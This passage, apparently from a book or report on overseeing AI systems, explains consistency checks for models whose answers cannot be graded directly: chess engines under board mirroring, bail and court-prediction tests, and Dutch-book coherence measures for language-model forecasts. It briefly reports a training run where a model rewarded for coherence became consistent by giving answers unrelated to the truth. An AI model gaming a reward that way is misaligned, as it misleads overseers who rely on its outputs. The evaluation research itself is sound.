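| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A change of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Such changes occurred in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, but that is still about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

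Leela gets stronger when it examines more positions before it answers. When the researchers raised the number of positions from 400, used in the main tests, to 3,200, violations of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of only 3 for changes above 0.05 and 6.6 for changes above 0.25. The decline was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If that line continued, reducing violations tenfold would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

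As violations become rarer, testing random positions wastes more effort. In an *adversarial search*, the tester uses the results so far to decide where to look next. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Leela's evaluation of each one changed when they rotated the board by 180°. They kept the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, made small random alterations, and repeated this for up to 20 generations.

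With Leela examining 1,600 positions per answer, the adversarial search found changes above 0.75 in 0.09% of the 50,000 boards it tried, compared with 0.01% for random boards. The ninefold difference is rough because it compares about 45 boards with about 5. Two more runs of the search found 0.2% and 0.08%. The search found fewer small changes than random testing, but large changes matter more to an overseer. The researchers expect that errors in stronger models may become so rare that only adversarial search can find them, but they don't know whether it will find the important ones efficiently.

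### Whether a violation is a bug

Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also violated all four rules. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues questioned how much such violations mean. They repeated an earlier study in which Stockfish had looked only ten half-moves ahead. Four strong players they interviewed considered that depth too shallow for any use.

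In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns when it searched to a depth of 20. After White and Black exchanged positions, it should have given Black the same advantage, but it gave Black 2.17 pawns. At depths of 19 and 21, the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance. The researchers also ran much longer searches on 200 realistic positions, and in each position the disagreements stopped beyond some depth.

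The cause was the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Mirroring a position changes that order, which affects the result of a search that stops early. When the researchers forced Stockfish to use the same order for both positions, 95% of the discrepancies at depth 10 disappeared for random positions and 64% for realistic ones. At depth 20, the same change removed only 10% for random positions and 5% for realistic ones, although many of the remaining discrepancies were small. The researchers call this behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because a permanent fix would slow the program down without making it play better.

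The two studies are compatible. If Stockfish gives two equivalent positions different evaluations, at least one evaluation is wrong, but this does not mean anyone should rewrite the program. A player who has to rely on one of those evaluations should let the program search longer.

### Bail decisions and human rights cases

Judges' bail decisions are also hard to check, because nobody finds out whether a suspect kept in jail would have committed a crime if released, and because people disagree about what a fair decision is. But most would agree that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant get bail.

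Fluri and colleagues tested this rule on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, using the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect they created ten variants with a better or worse record, for example by adding an earlier crime or turning a misdemeanour into a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model treated a suspect more favourably for having a worse record or less favourably for having a better one.

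Most of these changes were smaller than the headline suggests. A worse record turned a refusal into a release in only three cases, and a better record turned a release into a refusal in seven. The other 68 involved an answer of "undecided". A different sampling setting also reduced the 78 violations to 21. The researchers think the model was fairly consistent here because each case had only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them, but a simple rule may still be a bad one.

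Their other legal test used a small language model they had trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It was right about 82% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo reworded one fact in each case, and the researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction changed only if it had started close to 50%.

They then used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that fact. This reversed half of the model's predictions of no violation and 7% of its predictions of a violation. An overseer who can look inside a model may therefore find inconsistencies that random rewording would miss.

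### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Nobody can mark a forecast until the event has happened or failed to happen, but the laws of probability apply at once. Fluri and colleagues used four rules:

- **Negation:** The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrasing:** Four wordings of one question must get the same answer.
- **Monotonicity:** Some quantities can only move in one direction. The men's 100-metre world record, for example, cannot be slower in 2040 than in 2035.
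- **Bayes' rule:** P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(B) × P(A given B), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
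| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance explains only a small part of this inconsistency. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers differed by more than 0.2 on 31% of the questions when the researchers worded each question four ways, compared with 6% when they repeated the same wording four times. Some of its worst negation errors came from overlooking the word "not".

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo except on Bayes' rule, and the researchers concluded that complicated rules might continue to expose errors as models improve. But the last row is not comparable with the others, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products. Suppose a model gives the Republicans a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 45% chance of winning the popular vote, and thinks that if they win either one, they have an 80%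 chance of winning the other. The products are 0.40 and 0.36. They differ by only 0.04, but the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, which is already at the threshold. To reach that threshold on negation, the model would have to give an event and its opposite 60% each. (A later measure, based on how much a bettor could win from inconsistent forecasts, puts different rules on a common scale.)

### How consistent newer models are

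Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still break these rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with web search. Its squared error on negation was 0.047, so the probabilities it gave an event and its opposite typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the total was typically off by about 0.47. GPT-4's average miss on negation had been 0.10. These figures give no sign that the problem has gone away, but they don't show that GPT-5.1 is worse, because the questions were different and squaring gives large misses more weight.

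How consistent a model's answers are depends heavily on whether it sees the related questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 30 sets of forecasting questions. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke almost every consistency rule more than half the time, counting even small mismatches. When the related questions were in one conversation, Gemini was inconsistent on only 10% of the sets and Gemma on one set in 30.

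So the models could apply the rules when they saw what they had to be consistent with. This may also be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models on outcomes of the same event, such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 and one above $220,000. As with verification questions, an overseer should ask related questions where the model can't see its earlier answers. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this with models that act as judges, changing one fact at a time in a real court document and putting each version in a separate query.

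There is some evidence that larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they change their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between consistency with the rule and the logarithm of the number of parameters. However, all the models still changed their beliefs by less than the rule requires.

Language models do far worse than Leela on the chess consistency tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180°. Even the most consistent model gave both positions evaluations within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected a rotated position for having more than one king on a side, although every position had one king of each colour. The models had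 evidently misread the notation, so many of these failures are not evidence of how well they judge a chess position. Five of the six also answered without reasoning beforehand, which may have worsened their results.

### Writing a check for a new field

Tax software is a good example of a field without an answer key, because privacy laws make it hard to collect tax returns known to be correct. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check that compares similar taxpayers, whom the law should treat alike. The check revealed that the developers of an open-source tax program had failed to update it correctly for new legislation. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) compares this approach to legal precedent, under which courts decide similar cases the same way.

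Suppose that a delivery company uses an AI system to find the shortest route from its depot to 50 addresses and back. The system may be very good at this, and no person can check that a shorter route doesn't exist. The company could write a check as follows:

1. Define the true answer. Here it is the length in kilometres of the shortest legal route on a particular map.
2. Find a change to the question that has a predictable effect on the true answer. The company decides to add a 51st address.
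3. Prove the effect. Any route that visits all 51 addresses also visits the first 50, so the shortest route for 51 cannot be shorter than the shortest route for 50.
4. Look for exceptions. The map must stay the same, and a difference small enough to come from rounding should not count.
5. Try the rule on a few small cases with known answers.

If the system reports 84 km for 50 addresses and 79 km for 51, at least one answer is wrong. In this case, a driver can test the second answer by following its route. If the route reaches all 51 addresses in 79 km, the first answer is wrong, because the van could have taken the same route for the original 50.

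Another rule may sound just as obvious but is false: if the company replaces an address with one closer to the depot, the shortest route should not get longer. Suppose all 50 addresses are on a straight road north of the depot, and the farthest is 12 km away. The shortest route is 24 km. The company then replaces an address 10 km to the north with one 5 km to the south. The van must still drive to the farthest address and back, plus 5 km south and back, so the shortest route is now 34 km. The system correctly answers 24 and 34, but a company using this rule would conclude that the system had made an error. The company would have discovered the problem at step 3, when it tried to prove the rule.

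Fluri and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in their bail test. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime. A longer criminal record normally makes this more likely, but beyond some number of crimes, one more could conceivably make it less likely, so a model that predicted a lower risk for the longer record might be right. The researchers instead asked whether to grant bail, because releasing someone for having committed more crimes would be unfair whatever the true risk.

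Castling causes the same kind of problem in chess. Reflecting a position left to right puts the kings on squares from which they cannot castle, so a position where castling was possible is not equivalent to its reflection. This applied to 349 of the 500 pairs in Hu and colleagues' reflection test. To address this, the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally, which makes the rule approximately true for the pairs they used.

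Fluri and colleagues checked their automatic paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning. They expect that overseers of better models may have to accept less sound rules to find any errors, and then have people or trusted models examine each reported violation. If 60% of the reports are real, as in Cho and colleagues' sample, reviewers will see two false alarms for every three real errors.

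### Forecasts that change the outcome

A rule that seems sound can fail when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a bank will collapse this month. If the published forecast is 5%, customers leave their money in the bank and the risk stays at 5%. If it is 90%, they rush to withdraw and the risk rises to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. A model that answered 5% to one wording of the question and 90% to another would violate the paraphrasing rule, even though either answer could be accurate on its own.

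Fluri and colleagues' method collects all the forecasts separately and assumes that each question has one true answer, so it would need changes before anyone used it on forecasts like these. The same difficulty arises when an overseer rejects a model's recommended action because of a failed check, since the model's prediction of what would happen next may have been based on the overseer following the recommendation.

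### How much a pass is worth

A model can pass a consistency check because its mistakes agree with each other, as they did for the octahedron, or because the overseer didn't think of the right rule. To measure how often wrong answers look consistent, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked models from two leading families questions about finance and scored the consistency of each answer from 0 to 1 in ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8.

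If 90% of right answers also score at least 0.8, a high score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the same as the dark windows in the landlord example.

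## Measuring the coherence of forecasts before outcomes are known

Each forecasting rule in the previous section tests one part of *coherence*. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the exact condition, which is that 100% can be divided among the possible outcomes in a way that produces every number in the set. Researchers have since measured how far models fall short of coherence and compared the results with the models' accuracy once the outcomes were known.

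### Bets that win whatever happens

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If the model had to trade at those probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given party wins. A bettor could sell the model one ticket on each party and collect $1.20. Only one party can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*.

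If someone's confidence in a statement and in its opposite adds up to even slightly more than 100%, betting on those beliefs can guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident in each and pays $1.02 for two bets that together will return exactly $1.

If the model gave each party 40%, the bettor would buy both tickets for 80 cents instead. But this guarantees a profit only if one of the two parties is certain to win. If an independent could also win, both tickets might be worthless, and the 40% forecasts are coherent as long as the independent gets the remaining 20%. The bettor therefore needs an auxiliary assumption about which outcomes are possible.

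The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes a profit in every outcome, exists against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent. Coherent probabilities can all be derived from a single division of 100% among the possible outcomes. Under that division, each bet's price equals its average payout, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero and none can make a profit in every outcome.

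The other half of the proof is geometric. Ignoring independents, the outcome is (1, 0) if the Democrats win and (0, 1) if the Republicans do. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies above the line, so a bettor can profit by selling both tickets; if it lay below, the bettor would buy both. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid, but any forecast outside it still lies beyond one of its flat faces, and the direction back towards that face determines what the bettor should buy and sell.

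*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that the theorem is useful for evaluating models. If an overseer searches a model's answers for every possible Dutch book and finds none, those answers obey the laws of probability, and no further test of their coherence is needed.

### What coherence guarantees about accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

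Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, a forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 60% chance and says so, she expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 65%, she expects 0.2425. If the score were the unsquared gap, she would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so she could improve her expected score by exaggerating.

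For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better (lower) Brier score whatever happens. In the election example, 60% for each party scores (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 0.26, whichever of them wins, while 50% for each scores 0.25. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, according to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous scoring rule that, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

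This guarantee concerns only one particular coherent alternative, so an incoherent model can still score better than a coherent one. Suppose one model gives the Democrats a 90% chance of winning and the Republicans 30%, a second model gives 10% and 90%, and the Democrats win. The incoherent model's mean squared error is 0.05, and the coherent model's is 0.81. Predd and colleagues also prove that no coherent set of forecasts scores better than a different coherent set in every outcome. An overseer therefore can't use the laws of probability to decide which of two coherent models to believe.

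### Ten rules for related forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built their tests from the ten rules below. "A or B" includes the case where both happen.

| Rule | What the forecasts must obey |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
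| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The consequence rule applies the idea of a consequence test to probabilities. The two forecasts for Argentina in the previous section broke this rule.

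The conditional rule connects three forecasts. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 60% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, then the chance that it wins and cuts taxes should be 30%. The landlord's beliefs about his tenant satisfied the expected evidence rule, because the average of the beliefs he might end up with, weighted by how likely each was, was the 50% he started with.

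The researchers collected 242 questions with known answers from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined them into related sets, and a further check removed flawed sets, such as those in which one question wasn't quite the opposite of the other. The researchers also left out combinations that nobody would ask about, such as what SpaceX would be worth if Sri Lanka grew more rice. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

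### Putting violations on one scale

Fluri and colleagues had scored each rule by a different formula, which made it hard to compare a violation of Bayes' rule with one of negation. Paleka and colleagues instead ask how much a bettor could win. If prices never moved, the bettor could repeat a winning trade for ever, so they assume a bookmaker who changes the price of a ticket as people trade it. A bettor who moves the price from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For forecasts *a* and *b* of an event and its opposite, it is

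−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, and the measure is 0.010. To win this amount, the bettor moves the price of the event from 0.5 down to 0.449 and the price of its opposite from 0.6 down to 0.551, so that the two prices add up to 1. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.107 on the first trade and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second, so the profit is 0.010 either way.

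The researchers also define a *frequentist measure*. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happened. Even if the simulation were perfect, a forecast for an event and a separate forecast for its opposite would rarely add up to exactly 1. The frequentist measure compares the actual gap with this kind of chance error. For negation it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

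A tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero. For 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.1/0.70, or 0.14. With 400 simulations, the chance error would have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.035, so a gap of 0.1 is nearly three standard deviations. The researchers count a gap of at least 2.58 standard deviations as a violation, because chance alone would produce one that large only 1% of the time.

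| Forecast for the event | Forecast for its opposite | Arbitrage measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 89% | 1% | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| *Counts as a violation from* | | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Both thresholds leave room for noise, because a model that answers 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not badly flawed. Both measures are also stricter near 0% and 100%. The totals in the second and fourth rows are equally far from 100%, but a forecast of 1% for the opposite implies that the event fails to happen one time in a hundred, while a forecast of 89% for the event implies that it fails to happen about one time in nine.

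The same scale works for the other rules. If the model in the tax example kept its 50% and 60% but gave 40% instead of 30% for both events together, the arbitrage measure would be 0.011, about the same as for giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation.

### Whether the more coherent forecasters were more accurate

Paleka and colleagues calculated both kinds of score for forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, some with written reasoning and some without. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. The last column shows which rules a forecaster would satisfy by answering 50% to every question.

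| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
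| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

These correlations use the arbitrage measure. The frequentist measure gave higher overall figures, 0.85 and 0.66.

Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules. It breaks the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it breaks the other two for similar reasons. On the news questions, these three rules correlate most strongly with accuracy. This may be because a forecaster can satisfy the other seven by staying close to 50%, but needs some idea of how events depend on each other to satisfy these three.

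Two OpenAI models show the same split on the news questions. The reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule more often than the simpler GPT-4o mini (52% of cases compared with 43%), and also the consequence rule (18% compared with 10%). But it broke the conditional rule less often (66% compared with 88%).

Only the strongest of these correlations mean much on their own. The researchers compared at most 14 forecasters, after excluding any that did worse than answering 50% to every question, and several were the same model prompted in two ways. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.2, so the negative correlation for negation could easily be chance. The interval for 0.92 would be about 0.76 to 0.97, but 0.92 is the highest of many correlations, so it is probably inflated by some luck.

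Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge a confounder, since better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. They compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined arbitrage score therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting.

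Coherence tests, unlike an exam, can be tailored to the forecasts that an overseer cares about. The researchers also released 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use to compare forecasters now.

### Checking every implication at once

A model's forecasts can satisfy a list of rules and still be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives each of them a 40% chance. Any two of these forecasts are consistent, since they add up to only 80%. But all three add up to 120%, so a bettor who sells a 40-cent ticket on each candidate, which pays $1 if that candidate wins, will collect $1.20 and pay out $1.

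Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid choosing rules by searching for the best Dutch book against all of a model's answers together. They list every outcome that the questions can distinguish and calculate

profit = the maximum, over all stakes *b*, of the minimum, over all outcomes *j*, of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A positive stake *bᵢ* means buying tickets on event *i*, and a negative one means selling them. The sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1, because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly.

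In one worked example, a model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gives 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A full ticket pays 1 if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow tickets and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor makes 0.0111 in either case.

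The profit per unit staked is also the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent. If the model raised both narrow forecasts by 0.0111 and lowered the wide one by 0.0111, they would add up. They could not add up if all three changes were smaller than that. In the election example, the bettor made 20 cents on tickets worth $2, or 0.1 per unit staked, and the model would have to lower each 60% forecast by 0.1, to 50%.

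Searching every combination of outcomes is practical only for small sets of events, because each added event can double the number of combinations. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock forecasts

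Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Those ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bettor could have guaranteed an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against it. In 48 of the 100 cases, the profit was at least 0.001, 20 times the most that rounding to four decimal places could cause. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, against which the average guaranteed profit was 0.1994 per unit staked.

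Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Coherence also separated the models better, with clear differences in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 for accuracy.

Part of this correlation arises because incoherence itself worsens a Brier score. The proof by Predd and colleagues implies that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers the sum of squared errors by at least the square of the distance moved. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one of the 14 forecasts would typically have to move by about 0.2. Incoherence therefore adds at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, to its Brier score, and the scores of all 15 models span only 0.019. Knowledge of the outcomes could also have contributed to the correlation, because the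 training data of several models may extend beyond the dates in the test. A model that had learned the outcomes in training would look both accurate and coherent.

General ability doesn't fully explain the ranking, since GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the ranking would be the same with other prompts or for forecasts of anything other than stock returns.

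The researchers ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they asked about two stocks together, for instance whether both would fall sharply on the same day, and found more incoherence. Adding questions can never reduce the best Dutch book, so some of this increase was inevitable. They therefore also compared sets that all had eight events. In the linked sets, some of the probabilities had to add up to another, and the other sets lacked this constraint. The linked sets were more incoherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. However, they also had one more equation to violate, because a richer logical connection between events means more equations that their probabilities must satisfy.

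Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect and in some cases raised incoherence about tenfold. The two worst were a statement that the user felt optimistic and one that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts less coherent. If a remark shifts every answer towards 70%, the forecasts for an event and its opposite can no longer add up to 100%.

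Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but naming the company or adding a news headline made them less so. Averaging five answers to each question made little difference, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence, much as it did for Gemini in the tests by Filbry and colleagues.

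Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the ten-year forecasts until the mid-2030s.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, although anyone who bets against her will win. A forecaster is also coherent if she treats unrelated events as tosses of a fair coin, giving each one 50%, any two together 25% and at least one of two 75%. Her forecasts satisfy the conditional rules too, but they contain no information.

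Dragonevskiy found signs of coherence that comes from overconfidence in real models. He gave small open models 600 sets of related statements, some about real places and some about invented ones, and looked for Dutch books among the answers. The typical guaranteed profit was 0.024 against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and almost zero against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions. This drop isn't clear evidence of progress, because the larger two models were almost certain of nearly everything, and a model that always answers 0% or 100% easily satisfies many of the coherence rules.

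The 7-billion-parameter model was confident but inconsistent when tested on a statement and its negation, or on different wordings of the same statement. A bettor exploiting this inconsistency would typically make a profit of 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on which of two rivers is longer. The maximum for such a pair is 0.5, which the bettor earns when the model is certain of both a statement and its opposite. On capital cities, which the model knew, the profit was zero. SmolLM3-3B, from a different family, was correctly more confident about real things than about invented ones.

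In a training experiment, Dragonevskiy rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter model for coherence as well as for correct answers to factual questions. In half of the runs, the model became coherent by giving answers that no longer depended on what was true. Some models answered 50% to everything, and others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but factually wrong.

The correlations in both large studies compare models rather than individual forecasts, so they are group-level data, like the figures on hormones and breast cancer. If coherence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.91 means that the more coherent of two models is also the more accurate about 87% of the time. The correlation of 0.49 on the news questions lowers that to about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. These correlations can help an overseer choose between two forecasters, but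 they don't give the probability that the chosen model is right about a particular election.

Improving accuracy also seems to improve coherence more reliably than improving coherence improves accuracy. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and others in which training a model on the outcomes of past events also made its forecasts more coherent, although the training did not reward coherence. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

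## Correcting and training models with consistency

If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one has to change, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the first figure cannot be lower than the second. The forecaster could raise the first to 50%, lower the second to 40%, or set both to 45%.

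Changing the forecasts from 40% and 50% to 45% each is a *projection*, which replaces them with the nearest set that obeys the rules. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the projection makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as it always does when forecasts move to the nearest set that obeys the rules. But someone who only wants to know whether the candidate will win by 1% gets a worse answer. Avoiding this requires some reason to trust one forecast more than the other.

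### Repairing forecasts one rule at a time

The easiest way to correct a model is to tell it about the rule. Researchers who tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 also tried a prompt that made the model write down the opposite of each question and then answer both together. A model asked a question in one conversation and its opposite in another should then reason about the same pair both times. The table shows how often the models strongly violated three rules with and without this prompt.

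| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, without | GPT-3.5-turbo, with | GPT-4, without | GPT-4, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Both models improved on negation but showed no sign of a general improvement. Some of the other changes may be due to chance, since GPT-4's increase on paraphrasing is only five questions. Another prompt had the models put each question into a standard wording before answering. This didn't reduce paraphrasing violations, partly because the models didn't always produce the same standard wording.

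Paleka and colleagues wrote ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecasts without changing the model. It writes questions related to the original one and asks the model for a forecast on each. It then treats the forecasts as prices and calculates how they would move if a bettor traded on them to collect the guaranteed profit used in the arbitrage measure. The resulting prices are consistent with each other, so the program returns the new price of the original question as its forecast. For example, if the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the program answers 44.9%.

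Even so, the program's own answers can be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers the first question by combining the first two forecasts, which gives about 55%, and the second by combining the last two, which gives about 65%. Running the program on its own output narrows such gaps, but each round multiplies the number of forecasts it needs.

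Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program targeted, most of all on negation, and targeting negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other rules, or more accurate. The program had no information about which of two conflicting forecasts was better, so it could only compromise between them.

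### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

A forecast from a language model usually comes with reasons, and these may show which of two conflicting forecasts deserves more trust. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to use them:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one. They include its opposite, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. On average, this gives a group of about seven questions.
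2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, with a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the group and produces a new probability for each question.

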